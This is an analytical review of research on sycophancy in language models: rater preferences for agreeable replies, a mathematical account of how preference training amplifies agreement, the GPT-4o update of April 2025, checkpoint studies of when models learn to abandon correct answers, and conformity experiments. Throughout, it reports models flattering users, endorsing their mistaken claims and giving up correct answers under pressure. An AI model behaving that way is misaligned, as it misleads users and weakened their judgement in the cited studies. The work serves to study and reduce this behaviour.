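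Many requests for advice contain no fact to check, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a reply protects the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. In pairs of replies to 1,445 advice queries, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred replies also avoided clear guidance more often (58% against 54%), but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. The pattern was similar in 10,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, where 47% of preferred replies and 41% of rejected ones were indirect. Raters may like indirect replies for reasons other than protecting face, since hedging can also be a sign of care.

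Agreement is often the right response, so counting agreeable replies doesn't show whether raters reward too much of it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* separates replies by whether the user's claim deserved agreement. An AI grader scored each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

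| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters in all three datasets leaned towards agreement, but ties were the most common result, and the lean was often strongest where the user was right. The last column is more worrying, because on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies from competing models, people clearly favoured replies that endorsed a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, people slightly favoured replies that didn't endorse the claim. So how much raters reward agreement depends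 on who they are and what they are judging.

Raters also preferred validation more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. This looks a little like meeting the user's expectations, although the raters were not necessarily the users themselves.

### How people rate advice about themselves

The preference should be stronger when people rate replies about their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chat model over eight turns.

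Participants rated the replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the supportive model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But the supportive replies worsened their judgement, making them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from people giving lower ratings to a model that criticised them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, then picked one to continue with. They picked the sycophantic model 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended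 to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

That makes it hard to explain the preference by mistaken judgements of accuracy alone. They do play some part, because Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest.

Raters favour agreement, but only slightly in most training data. Finished models show a much stronger tendency to agree. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested 11 models on advice queries, the models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people answering the same queries. If rater preferences cause much of that difference, training must amplify them.

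### How training can amplify a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when this happens. They treat preference training as a trade-off. The model should earn as much reward as possible, but it pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. A number β sets the balance, and a higher β means more pressure to earn reward. The best solution to this trade-off has a simple form, called a tilted policy:

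π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives reply y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward for that reply. We multiply each reply's starting probability by e raised to β times its reward, then divide by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Replies with high rewards become more common, but a reply that the starting model would never give still has probability zero.

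To see what this does to agreement, let g be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g is then the rate of agreement. Before training this is E[g], averaged over the starting model's replies. After training it is E[g·e^(βr)] / Z, and Z is just E[e^(βr)]. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the covariance theorem:

change in agreement = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

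Agreement therefore rises when the starting model's agreeing replies tend to get higher weights than its corrections, and falls when they tend to get lower ones. Under weak pressure, agreement rises if agreeing replies earn a higher reward on average than corrections.

Suppose β is 1 and every agreeing reply earns a reward 1 higher than every correction. Each agreeing reply then gets e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of a correction. If the starting model agrees 40% of the time, its new rate is:

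(0.40 × 2.72) / (0.40 × 2.72 + 0.60) ≈ 64%

If it agrees only 2% of the time, the same reward gives:

(0.02 × 2.72) / (0.02 × 2.72 + 0.98) ≈ 5%

The first model's rate rises by 24 percentage points and the second's by about 3. For a starting rate p, the covariance in the theorem is p(1 − p) times the gap between the average weights of agreeing replies and corrections. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 for the first model and about 0.02 for the second. A model that is nearly certain London is the capital of the UK will give that answer whatever the user believes. It hardly ever agrees with the user's mistake, so training has little agreement to reinforce. A model that is uncertain produces both kinds of reply, and even a modest reward can noticeably change how often it agrees.

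This protection has limits. The error rate still more than doubles, from 2% to 5%, and if β were 5 instead of 1, the second model would end up agreeing about 75% of the time.

This is another reason more yielding on harder questions doesn't show which kind of influence caused it. A model trained on approval would yield most when it is unsure, even if the reward didn't depend on whether the objection was good evidence.

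Average rewards can mislead when the pressure is strong, because a few very appealing sycophantic replies can outweigh many poor ones. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies get 0 and the tenth gets 5. Agreeing replies get less on average, so weak pressure reduces agreement. But with β at 1, the average weight of an agreeing reply is about 15.7, against 2.7 for a correction, and agreement rises.

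### From raters to rewards

The reward itself comes from raters. In the usual method, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two rewards determines how often raters should prefer one reply to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(r₁ − r₀)

Shapira and colleagues prove that, if this model fits the raters' choices, agreeing replies receive higher rewards on average exactly when the log-odds of raters choosing them over corrections are positive on average. It isn't enough for raters to favour agreement in most pairs, because they may favour it only mildly in those and strongly reject it in the rest.

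By the same formula, the worked example's reward advantage of 1 would require raters to choose the agreeing reply about 73% of the time. In Sharma and colleagues' analysis, the figure was at most about 56%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 0.24. With β at 1, that would raise a starting rate of 40% to only about 46%. To reach 64%, β would have to be about 4. A small bias can therefore have a large effect, but only if developers optimise hard enough. The 56% is an average over all kinds of prompts, and the bias on some of them could be much larger.

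To measure the bias on individual prompts, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added text in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. That is a large share, though the corrections scored higher on most prompts.

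They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. This result is close to a mathematical certainty, since reward scores both sorted the prompts and picked the replies. It does show that average rewards were a good enough guide in practice, and that rare, extreme rewards did not reverse the result.

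Sharma and colleagues' earlier tests with the reward model for Claude 2 were similarly mixed. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured, including changing answers to match the user's belief. But some forms increased during Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences at this stage can't fully explain its sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues' theory likewise covers only the sycophancy that optimisation adds. In the worked example, subtracting 1 from the reward of every agreeing reply would keep the rate at 40%, but it wouldn't explain why the rate started there.

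Preference training can also increase agreement even when raters have not rewarded it. A reward model only approximates human preferences, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that such models favored sycophantic replies in ways that did not match those preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how a model could learn to abandon correct answers from comparisons unrelated to agreement, depending on which other model had generated the training replies.

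AI judges can add their own bias. In another experiment in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose scoring instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played these values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to make the judge favour sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The result weakens the case for attributing an increase in sycophancy after preference training to human approval.

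### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case in which user approval may have changed a widely used model. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI wrote in a fuller account that the update had combined a reward based on users' clicks with changes to memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

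The clicks differ from most of the ratings discussed so far because they come from the person in the conversation. Someone who describes a quarrel with a friend and then clicks thumbs-up is rating a reply about their own conduct, as participants did in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt rather than from someone else, partly because people prefer replies that match their own mistaken beliefs. They did not test this, but the GPT-4o episode is what we would expect if they are right.

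Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In an A/B test before launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's other evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

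The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests look good.

OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell from the episode how much the clicks contributed. But even if they had little effect on the model's training, users' favourable reactions were part of OpenAI's reason for releasing it, so it is hard to explain the episode without giving approval some role.

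### A habit or an aim

The evidence that approval contributed to chat models' yielding is therefore fairly strong, but it shows much less about what the models learned. The tilted policy depends only on the starting probabilities of replies and the rewards they earned, so it describes how often a model will agree but not how it arrives at its answer.

One model could go from 40% to 64% agreement by learning a general habit of backing down, and another by representing what each user would like to hear, perhaps to gain their approval. If both gave the same replies to the training prompts, we couldn't use the raters' choices or the theorem to distinguish them.

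## Finding the training stage at which yielding appears

Finding out when a model learned something can help narrow down what it learned. Some developers of open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Researchers can then give the base model and each later checkpoint the same question and the same objection.

If a base model already yields, it must have learned to do so from the text it was trained to predict. Meincke and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on human writing come to act as if they had human social motives. Whether copied conformity can count as normative depends on the standard we apply, but the model would not have learned it from approval. If yielding first appears during preference training, approval is a more likely source. If it first appears during supervised fine-tuning, the result is harder to interpret,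 because human judgement shapes the model only indirectly at that stage.

### An early disagreement

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first studies contradicted one another. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions a user had stated, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger base PaLM models, where it grew with model size and increased further with instruction tuning. That same year, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

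### Separating influence from firmness

Yao and colleagues suspected that some of the disagreement came from counting changed answers. A model changes its answer only if a suggestion outweighs how firmly the model held that answer, so the count mixes two things. To separate them, they showed models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" in front, and read off the probability of each letter. They then calculated:

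- gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)
- push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

Suppose a question offers only London and Edinburgh as answers, and a base model gives London 75%. Its log-odds gap is ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1. When a user suggests Edinburgh, London drops to 29% and the gap falls to about −0.9. The push was 2, and the model changes its answer. Now suppose a chat model starts with London at 99%, a gap of about 4.6. The same push leaves a gap of 2.6, with London still at 93%. The suggestion shifted the gap equally in both models, but a count of changed answers would include only the base model.

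Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models. Training after the base stage made the typical lead of a model's top answer over its runner-up roughly two to twenty times larger, but improved accuracy much less. Because of this larger lead, the later checkpoints changed their answers less often than their base models when a suggestion came before the question, even though suggestions pushed them no less strongly.

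The base models already responded differently to different speakers. Yao and colleagues chose ten pairs of speakers, such as a professor and a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and checked whether each base model ranked the pair in the same order as the released models trained from it. Across four datasets, the order matched in 196 of 200 cases. This suggests that models learn from text which speakers to believe, which is closer to informational influence than to a wish for acceptance.

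But in the base models, merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. The unreliable stranger moved base models about as much as this bare mention did, and models gave less weight to unreliable sources only after later training.

A user who insisted on an answer moved the models more than a professor did, which is also odd if credibility is what counts. This may not be an early sign of deference to users, because the user's advantage over the professor shrank or reversed in larger base models. In the OLMo-2 base model, it also reversed when Yao and colleagues labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", the opposite of what we would expect if the model were trying to please its user.

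### Giving up an answer in conversation

Capitulation followed a different pattern. After a model answered, Yao and colleagues replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative. They could measure only three base models this way, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter. On general-knowledge questions, these models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of certainty, and almost none when they were most certain.

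Every later checkpoint gave up more of its correct answers than its base model did. The released models gave up over half of their correct answers on the questions where they were least certain, and Llama 3.1 Instruct gave up nearly all of them. On the questions where they were most certain, the released models still gave up between 6% and 52%.

Much of the yielding was present after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, the rate was highest at that stage, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at every stage. If rewards for agreement were the main cause, we would expect the largest increase at preference training in both models.

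Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the later checkpoints changed their answers on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Several models switched about as often from high-confidence answers as from low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that these models were complying with the user's disagreement rather than updating on evidence, because evidence should change a confident answer less easily than an uncertain one.

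This is a reasonable argument, but the highest switching rates support it less than they seem to. OLMo-2 changed all of its most certain answers, which could also happen if it treated the user's reply as extremely strong evidence. Models that kept some of their most certain answers support the argument better, but even their results don't distinguish a habit of backing down from a wish for acceptance.

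It is also unclear why the base models keep their answers. A model trained only to continue text may repeat a letter because it already appears in the text, which isn't the same as standing by an answer.

### Three models followed through training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the usual explanation more directly in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They followed three open models through training and scored them on three kinds of sycophancy. The rebuttal test measures how often a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one after a rebuttal. The opinion test, adapted from Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model sides with a user's stated view, so 50% is neutral. The advice test averages four scores from ELEPHANT, which measures face-saving in replies to personal questions.

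| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
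| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The 92% figure understates the importance of preference training in some cases because it counts everything the base model already did. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the end of preference training, and fine-tuning accounted for 12.7 of those points (64%). The advice average also leaves out how often a model avoided giving clear guidance to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Preference training increased this avoidance by 18 points in OLMo 3 and 16 points in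 Tülu 3, but reduced it slightly in SmolLM3.

Still, the table is hard to reconcile with the view that preference training creates most sycophancy. The largest late increase, almost 12 points on OLMo 3's opinion score, came from the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That stage is designed to reward answers that can be checked rather than answers that people like.

The advice scores also suggest that the models weren't simply copying people. Human replies to open-ended advice questions validated the asker 19% of the time. The base models did so in 37% to 47% of their coherent replies, and the fine-tuned checkpoints in 65% to 84% of all replies. Other human writing may be warmer than these replies, but fine-tuning clearly increased validation.

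The base models' opinion scores of about 72% may reflect the format of the questions rather than yielding. A typical question opens with a researcher called Mark introducing himself and stating his view. It then asks for agreement or disagreement with a related claim and ends with "Answer:". Because the plain text doesn't mark a change of speaker, a base model that sides with Mark may be predicting what Mark would answer. This could explain part of what Perez and colleagues observed in 2022.

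### Why the results for base models differ

On the rebuttal test, Yang and colleagues' base models gave up correct answers more often than the models fine-tuned from them. Yao and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, so the difference must come from the tests.

Yao and colleagues' bare challenge doesn't suggest another answer, while all of Yang and colleagues' rebuttals suggest a wrong one. Some rebuttals add a claim of expertise, an invented justification or a citation to a paper that does not exist. When Yao and colleagues named an alternative in their follow-up, the Llama base model switched away from about half of its correct answers, regardless of how certain it had been. This is close to the 59% in the table.

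Half of Yang and colleagues' rebuttals also come before the question, as a note giving the wrong answer at the start of a fresh prompt. The prompt contains no earlier answer for the model to give up, so it tests deference to a claim, which Yao and colleagues found in base models too. For the other half, the base model's prompt ends with "Revised Answer:", and a changed answer is the natural way to continue that text.

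These differences probably explain most of the conflict, although neither team tried the other's wording. Base models don't necessarily resist a bare challenge, though. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues (2026) in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time when challenged this way.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds to the evidence that misleading cues rarely sway base models. Gupta and colleagues compared five base models with their released versions on seven kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact and an invented earlier answer from the model itself. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but answered wrongly, as the cue suggested, when it was included. Four of the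 base models made between 0.2% and 4% as many of these errors as their released versions. In OLMo-2, whose training stages they could compare, the error rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

This agrees with Yao and colleagues about the importance of fine-tuning, but it fits badly with their finding that released models change their answers less often when a suggestion comes before the question. The choice of cues may explain some of the difference. For example, OLMo-2's released version went along with an invented earlier answer about 99% of the time, a cue Yao and colleagues did not test. Gupta and colleagues left out "Are you sure?", so their results don't bear directly on capitulation.

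### Base models that have already seen assistants

The fifth base model in Gupta and colleagues' study, from the Qwen2.5 family, gave in more often than its released version. According to the developers' own report, they used earlier Qwen chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, which may explain the exception. Gupta and colleagues say they can't test whether it does, but the use of chat models shows that a "base model" isn't always trained on human writing alone.

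In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed this problem through 741 checkpoints of 30 models. They used short moral stories, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then compared how often the model reversed it after an opposing opinion and after a neutral remark.

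Before mid-training, the opposing opinion added 24 percentage points to OLMo 3 7B's chance of a reversal. Within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late part of pretraining on selected data that here included instructions, it added 59 points. Someone who tested only the finished base model would find plenty of yielding before any preference training and might wrongly conclude that the model had learned it from ordinary human text.

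Other models developed differently. K2-Horizon already yielded at its earliest published checkpoint. Apertus yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, even though its pretraining data also included instruction-style text. The typical change in yielding between the base and final versions was 11 points, up in some models and down in others. These figures probably overstate how easily a base model gives up its own answers, because the verdicts it was reversing were not its own. Near the end of its main pretraining, OLMo 3 reversed these verdicts 46% of the time even after a neutral remark.

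Huang and Cai also examined which questions a model yields on. A base model's yielding was a poor predictor of which questions its released version yielded on, after controlling for verdicts that each model reversed without pressure. For the Instruct version of OLMo 3, the fine-tuned checkpoint removed 53% of the remaining prediction error and the preference-trained checkpoint removed 92%. Part of this is expected because the preference-trained checkpoint is closest to the finished model. But models trained from the same base in different ways predicted each other much less well. A base model may therefore pass on a general tendency to yield, while later training determines which questions the model yields on.

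There is also evidence that models can represent sycophancy long before they behave like assistants. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 3 continue texts about a sycophantic character and its opposite, then calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. Adding this difference, called a direction, to the model's activity while it writes makes the text more sycophantic. A usable direction appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early checkpoints still worked on the fully trained chat model.

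A model can portray a flatterer without being one, and the same method also found a direction for an evil character. The result shows that later training didn't have to create sycophantic behaviour from nothing. It doesn't explain why a chat model would use that behaviour when a user objects.

### Preference training without human raters

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports the clearest increase in yielding at the preference stage. Its experiments used 1,000 factual questions that every model had answered correctly, followed by 11 challenges. OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training.

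Human approval played little part in producing the training pairs, so this result fits the approval explanation less well than it first appears to. For about half of the pairs, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write the preferred reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the rejected reply, assuming that the larger model's would be better. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of open models.

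The preferred replies didn't agree with the user more often, either. An AI judge found agreement in 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time.

The paper's explanation depends on the training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. If one model wrote all the preferred replies and another wrote all the rejected ones, the student can score better by becoming generally more like the first and less like the second, even in traits that no single pair shows. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student also learned to give in more often.

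The researchers tested this by swapping the labels. The student gave in 35% of the time when Qwen3-32B's replies were preferred and 0.6% of the time when the small model's were. They also trained 15 students on different pairs of models. The natural log of the ratio of the preferred teacher's rate to the rejected teacher's rate explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the students gave in.

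A GPT judge chose among replies from many models to make Tülu 3's preference pairs. With these pairs, the rate of yielding fell slightly at the preference stage. It more than doubled when the researchers replaced the replies with ones from the two Qwen models.

Yang and colleagues can draw only limited conclusions about human approval, because all three of their models learned from preferences that came mainly from AI judges or from a rule about model size. SmolLM3 used a version of Tülu 3's data. The results are good evidence that this kind of preference training adds little sycophancy on average, but much weaker evidence about training on human ratings, such as those in the datasets where people had a modest preference for agreement. Testing the effect of human ratings would require intermediate checkpoints from a model trained mainly on them.

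### Approval passed on by other models

Yielding that appears at supervised fine-tuning, before the model itself is trained on human ratings, could still have begun with approval. If a chat model already trained on such ratings writes the fine-tuning examples, a new model can learn to please raters by imitating it.

The records of how developers made their data make this plausible. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sizable portion of the fine-tuning data they studied came from frontier models that had gone through preference training. They could not trace the influence further back because the developers of those models haven't published detailed recipes.

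To examine the data itself, they found a sycophancy direction in each model, much as Moskvoretskii and colleagues had, and measured how strongly different training examples activated it. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. For each model, the four datasets that activated it most were also fine-tuning datasets.

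These scores probably don't measure sycophancy alone. One example Yang and colleagues print from a top-scoring dataset is a maths problem about how much Mr Johnson will spend taking his three children to the pool. They note that high scores tend to go with named people and cheerful words. As a first check on the reply about approval, they also scored the Stanford Human Preferences data, which came out lower than both the fine-tuning and the preference data. This is slight evidence against human approval as the source, and it is weaker still if the scores partly track cheerfulness.

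A more direct test comes from the experiments with the Qwen models. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train OLMo 3 to imitate the preferred replies, all written by other language models, without any rejected replies. The model then gave in to challenges more often than before, but the increase was less than half of what DPO had produced. A model can therefore learn some yielding by imitating another model's replies, even when those replies contain no obvious examples of it.

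That supports one half of the reply. The other half is that the imitated models learned to yield from human approval. We can't tell from this experiment whether they did, because they may have learned it from still earlier models. A better test would train two copies of a base model on the same prompts, one with replies written by people and the other with replies from a chat model trained on human ratings. If only the second copy started giving in to "Are you sure?", yielding inherited from a model trained on human ratings would be a much stronger explanation, especially if replies from a similar chat model trained without human ratings didn't have the same effect.

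## Separating the influence of speakers from that of repeated text

Experiments on conformity in language models usually follow Asch's design. The prompt shows several participants giving the same wrong answer before the model gives its own. If the model switches to the wrong answer, the cause could be the participants' opinions or just the repetition of that answer in the text. The switch counts as normative influence only if the model is responding to the participants.

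Yao and colleagues found that base models' answers shift noticeably when a prompt merely mentions an option. Hu and Qu later measured how much of the apparent conformity in chat models remains when the prompt contains no speakers.

### A wrong answer from nobody

The experiment used six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. Each model answered a question, saw six lines asserting a wrong answer, and then answered again. The wrong answer was the one to which the model had assigned the highest probability after its correct choice. The models gave their most probable answer each time, so any change had to come from the added text.

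In the condition with no source, each line read "The answer is B" (or another letter), under a note that this text had appeared before the final answer. Other conditions attributed the answer to numbered people, to named people speaking more naturally ("Alice: I'm fairly sure"), or to a panel of expert professors. Two control conditions asserted no answer.

| Text before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned | Difference from no source |
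|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% | −56.2 points |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | −46.8 points |
| Wrong answer, no source | 66.5% | 0 |
| Wrong answer, numbered people | 57.4% | −9.1 points |
| Wrong answer, named people | 66.8% | +0.3 points |
| Wrong answer, panel of experts | 79.4% | +12.9 points |

We can now split the expert panel's result into parts:

79.4 = 10.3 (asking again) + 56.2 (asserting the answer) + 12.9 (attributing it to experts)

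Without the no-source condition, a researcher would have credited the panel with the whole 69.1-point increase over a plain request to double-check. The panel accounts for only 12.9 of those points, or about 19%. For numbered people, the speaker's share is negative.

Even the 12.9 points may not reflect normative influence, because an expert's opinion is usually better evidence than a stranger's. The panel also mattered much less, adding only 2.1 points, when the models had to write an answer without seeing any options.

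### What the controls rule out

Hu and Qu checked several simpler explanations. In a placebo test, the six lines asserted an option that didn't exist, such as E when the choices ran from A to D. The models abandoned only 15.2% of their correct answers, so the format of the lines isn't enough to explain the effect. Rewording each of the six lines hardly changed the result (65.9%), so the effect doesn't depend on identical wording. It also persisted when the lines asserted a randomly chosen wrong option (60.7%).

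Another control kept the asserted wrong answer the same but varied a short clause giving its source. On two of the models and two of the datasets, the assertion overturned 97.0% of correct answers when no source was given, 91.5% when it was attributed to "a person", 98.7% for "an expert" and 98.9% for "a retrieved reference". The figure fell to 52.0% when the clause described the text as an unrelated random string.

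Hu and Qu suggest that models treat the assertion as evidence and use the source to decide how much weight to give it. This would make most of the effect informational, and the drop to 52.0% supports this view. But 52.0% is high for text that the prompt describes as random, given that the same two models abandoned only 7.5% of their correct answers on those datasets when asked to double-check. A random string is no evidence about science or general knowledge, so some of the effect looks more like the copying that Mauter and Liljeholm found in their gambling task.

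In a separate test on the two models, repeating a line didn't make it more influential. A single unattributed line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six identical lines overturned 74.7%. Hu and Qu think the repeated lines may have looked like tampering. One named speaker overturned 51.3%, and six different speakers overturned 62.7%. So an unattributed assertion can have more influence than a group of speakers, even without being repeated.

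The models' explanations would not have revealed any of this. When Hu and Qu asked models why they had changed their answers when no source was given, 95% of the explanations cited the content of the question, and only 1.4% mentioned reconsidering.

### Limits of the subtraction

The subtraction is valid only if adding a name changes nothing except the presence of a speaker, which is doubtful. "The answer is B" could come from an answer key, whereas "Person 1: The answer is B" is clearly one person's opinion. A name may therefore weaken the evidence while adding some social pressure, and the −9.1 points would be the sum of the two effects.

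The average also hides large differences between models. Numbered people raised the rate from 68.6% to 77.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 42.0% to 48.5% in Gemma 2 9B, but lowered it from 91.8% to 60.9% in Qwen2.5 7B. Hu and Qu show that a large effect doesn't require a speaker, but they don't show that speakers never add to it.

When all six lines asserted the correct answer without a source, the models still abandoned a correct answer 25.7% of the time. Part of the 66.5% must therefore come from the disruption of inserting text rather than from movement towards what it asserted. When the lines were attributed to named people, the models abandoned a correct answer only 16.2% of the time.

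If we subtract these figures from the results for wrong answers, the direction of the text made a difference of 40.8 points with no source and 50.6 points with named people. The named people also moved more probability onto the wrong answer (0.29 on average, compared with 0.21). By these measures, they had more influence than bare text. However, their lines used different and more varied wording, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the names.

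### Frontier models and plausible words

Hu and Qu's models are small, and stronger models might resist a bare assertion more easily. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six frontier models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models had to fill in a missing word, which is close to what language models learn to do in pretraining.

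Each model completed ten sentences 100 times. In one sentence, hikers on a hard climb look forward to a certain kind of view at the top. GPT-6 Sol's most frequent word was "breathtaking", and it also wrote "spectacular" at least 5% of the time. Another model then supplied words that GPT-6 Sol had never written. Some were close in meaning to "breathtaking" ("astonishing"), some somewhat similar ("impressive") and some very different ("obstructed").

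Next, the model chose one word from a set of two of these words and two fillers, again 100 times. It did this first on its own, then after the prompt listed other participants who had all picked whichever of the two words it had chosen less often. On its own, GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking". When ten participants had picked "spectacular", it chose that word 98% of the time, but it never switched to "obstructed".

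Across all six models, ten participants raised the share of choices for their word by:

- 49 percentage points if the model had used the word regularly itself
- 30 points if it had never used the word but the meaning was close to its favourite
- 24 points if the meaning was somewhat similar
- 0 points if the meaning was far away

One participant produced a shift of 22 points towards a word the model had used. The effect increased with the number of participants up to five, then changed very little.

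Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate shifts towards words the model had already used with informational influence, because the group may settle the model's choice between answers it finds plausible. They describe shifts towards words it had never used as closer to normative influence. They use these terms to label the two settings and do not claim that a model feels social pressure.

They are misleading even as labels, because whether someone had already thought of an answer doesn't tell us why they adopt it. If a friend suggests a crossword answer that hadn't occurred to me and it fits, I have learned something from her. If I had already considered two answers, I could still choose one just to please her.

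The results don't support this way of dividing the cases either. When the models chose between a close word and a somewhat similar word, neither of which they had written before, the group shifted their choices by 43 points. That shift would count as normative under the labels, but it is almost as large as the 49-point shift between words they had used themselves. A simpler explanation is that the models followed the group when the choice was close.

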